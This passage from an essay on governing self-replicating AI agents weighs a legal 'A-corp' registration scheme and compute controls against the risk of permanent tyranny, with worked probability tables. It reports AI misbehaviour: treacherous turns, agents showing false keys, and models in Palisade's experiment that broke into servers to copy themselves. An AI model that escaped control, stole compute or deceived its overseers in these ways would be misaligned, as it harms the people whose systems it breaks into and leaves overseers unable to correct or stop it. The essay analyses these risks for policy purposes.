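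This would discourage copying in two ways. A manager that copies itself has to share its company's assets with the copy or leave the copy with nothing. An escaped copy is also "unbanked", because a cloud company would rather sell to a registered A-corp it can sue. The paper compares weights without resources to DNA in a test tube.

The risk of losing property deters agents with modest opportunities much better than agents strong enough to take over a large part of the economy. Suppose an agent's A-corp owns $100,000, and the agent could gain another $50,000 by spreading illegally but would lose everything if caught. It does better by obeying the law as long as the chance of getting caught is above one in three. If it could gain $10 million, that chance would have to be above 99%.

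Arbel and colleagues discuss this danger as "treacherous turns", in which an AI behaves well until it is powerful enough not to. They reply that A-corps would lead agents to gather their wealth where courts can see and seize it, and that A-corps which benefit from trade and order have their own reasons to stop a rogue. But stopping rogues benefits every A-corp, including those that do nothing. Suppose a rogue would do $10 million of damage, spread evenly over 10,000 A-corps, and stopping it costs $50,000. Each A-corp would lose only $1,000, so none would pay the $50,000 by itself, although together they would save 200 times that amount. They would need a tax or a joint police force, and someone would still have to decide what that force may watch.

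If most of the A-corps ran on the same few models, a flaw in one model could also turn a large share of them rogue at the same time.

Enforcers have little leverage over a replicator through its property if it steals its compute. The models in Palisade's experiment broke into servers and never paid for anything. A-corps would therefore work best alongside better security, because a replicator that cannot break into machines has to rent them, and the sellers can then ask for its key.

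Arbel and colleagues do not think voluntary registration would be enough. Accident victims never had a chance to check an agent's key, and dishonest agents may show false ones. Some sellers prefer anonymous customers, and others would rather not know who their customers are. They therefore want the law to require agents that take significant actions to register, and to require businesses to check the agents' keys. Businesses that failed to check could share the liability for any harm.

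People acting for themselves would face no new checks under this plan, and the registry would normally hide the name of an agent's owner from the other party to a deal. But a replicator could pretend to be a person, so sellers would again need some way to tell people from agents. The registry would also become a near-complete list of who owned which agents. The plan would require much less monitoring than universal surveillance, but it would still monitor a growing part of the economy.

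*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes stronger rights for AI systems. They would own their weights and the compute they need, and these rights would be inalienable, like a person's right to bodily integrity. The paper predicts that humans and AIs would share an immediate interest in suppressing any superintelligence that tried to take over. Such rights might make AI systems more loyal to the legal order, but a court could not take compute away from an agent that misbehaved, which is the main sanction in Arbel and colleagues' proposal.

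Another doubt is whether ordinary legal incentives would work on AI agents. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) argues that the incentives, monitoring and enforcement used to control human agents currently have no simple equivalents for AI. Arbel and colleagues reply that their plan only requires an AI to act in ways that tend to achieve its goals and to recognise that losing its resources would get in the way, not to feel fear or desire. This is a reasonable assumption about a capable agent that makes long-term plans, but it is more doubtful for one that cares only about finishing its current task, since it may have no use for money afterwards.

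If the scheme succeeded, A-corps could come to own much of the economy, and people might lose influence to them. The paper's answer is that AI will create great wealth in any case, and that governments could tax A-corps and distribute the money. That depends on humans keeping political control while companies run by AI own most of the wealth.

### Comparing two catastrophes

The remaining alternative is to accept that some replicators may escape. Step 3 then fails, because enforcers who are allowed to miss some replicators don't have to watch or control every machine. This is a bad choice if one escape is likely to destroy civilisation, but total control could, at worst, produce a tyranny that nobody can overthrow.

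The adviser on chip controls thinks that slowing AI by controlling the world's compute would probably add significantly more risk than it removed, but gives no numbers. Supporters often present the choice as one between a large risk of extinction and a harmless delay. The adviser replies that whoever ran such a regime would hold enormous power, because the controls would be severe and compute is so important. They could use that power to make their rule permanent, especially when democracies are already weakening, and the result might be so cruel that it was worse than no future at all.

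In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within the next thousand years and last for at least another thousand. He called this a guess. If the risk is the same in every century, that is about 0.5% per century.

That figure can serve as the starting point for a comparison over the next hundred years. Every other input is an assumption. Suppose governments can choose between three policies:

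- **No special controls.** The chance of lasting tyranny stays at 0.5%.
- **Partial controls**, such as better security and monitoring of large data centres. These remove 60% of the risk of a replicator catastrophe, and the chance of tyranny rises to 1%.
- **Universal control.** This removes 90% of the risk of a replicator catastrophe, and the chance of tyranny rises to 3%.

If the two disasters are equally bad, the best policy is the one with the lowest chance of either. The table adds the two chances and ignores the small chance that both happen.

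| Chance of a replicator catastrophe without controls | No special controls | Partial controls | Universal control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 3.1% |
| 2% | 2.5% | 1.8% | 3.2% |
| 5% | 5.5% | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 10.5% | 5.0% | 4.0% |

If the original risk is 5%, universal control looks much better than doing nothing but is worse than partial controls. Someone who considered only universal control and doing nothing would therefore choose the wrong policy. Compared with partial controls, universal control removes another 30% of the original risk but adds two percentage points to the risk of tyranny. It becomes the best policy only if the original risk is above 2%/0.3, or about 6.7%.

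In general, let r be the share of the catastrophe risk that a policy removes, t the chance of tyranny under it, and v how bad tyranny is compared with a replicator catastrophe. Universal control (u) beats partial controls (p) when the original risk is greater than

v × (t_u − t_p)/(r_u − r_p)

This threshold moves a great deal when one input changes.

| Change to the assumptions | Universal control is best above |
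|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Universal control raises the chance of tyranny to only 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Partial controls remove only 30% of the risk | 3.3% |
| Tyranny is twice as bad as a replicator catastrophe | 13% |
| Partial controls remove 80% of the risk | 20% |
| Universal control raises the chance of tyranny to 10% | 30% |

Reasonable people could defend the assumptions in any of these rows, and the highest threshold is about 18 times the lowest. The comparison therefore cannot settle the dispute, but it does show how the answer depends on the assumptions. Someone who thinks a replicator catastrophe has a 5% chance should support universal control under the assumptions in the second and third rows, and oppose it under all the others.

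The risk of tyranny may be low, because a would-be world dictator has to gain control of much of the world, suppress all serious opposition and then pass power to successors for centuries. If each step had a one-in-five chance, the chance of all three would be 0.8%. But a system of universal control would make the first two much easier, since it would already reach into every country and could find opponents as well as replicators.

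In an extract quoted in his 2008 Econlib blog post, Caplan argues more broadly that, historically, problems people considered intolerable were often better than the cures. Countries that did little about poverty in the twentieth century often grew rich gradually, while some that waged "total war" on it starved their own people. He fears that exaggerated predictions of doom could become the excuse for a world government, and that uniting against a threat may be more dangerous than the threat.

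This is a useful warning, but it gives little guidance about replicators. Poverty does not double every few days, so a country that waits can still change its policy later. Caplan also wrote that it was unclear whether AI, or most of the other dangers in the book his chapter appeared in, threatened his readers more than air travel did. He wrote that long before any AI had copied itself from one server to another. His argument depends heavily on his low estimate of the other risks, just as an argument for universal control would depend on a high one. He was not greatly alarmed by his own 5% either, and added that anyone who feared for their future after reading the chapter was taking him too seriously.

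A reader of the post suggested a cheaper way to deal with rare disasters, using asteroids as an example. He wrote that people who worry about asteroids ask for a few tens of millions of dollars for telescopes and computers, and would ask for expensive space hardware only after finding one that posed a substantial risk. Governments could likewise pay now for better security and for monitoring in large data centres, then add stronger controls if small outbreaks of replicators proved hard to contain. This approach works for asteroids because astronomers can often predict an impact decades ahead. It would work for replicators only if weak ones appeared and spread before a dangerous one did, since the fastest could pass 1,000 copies within nine hours.
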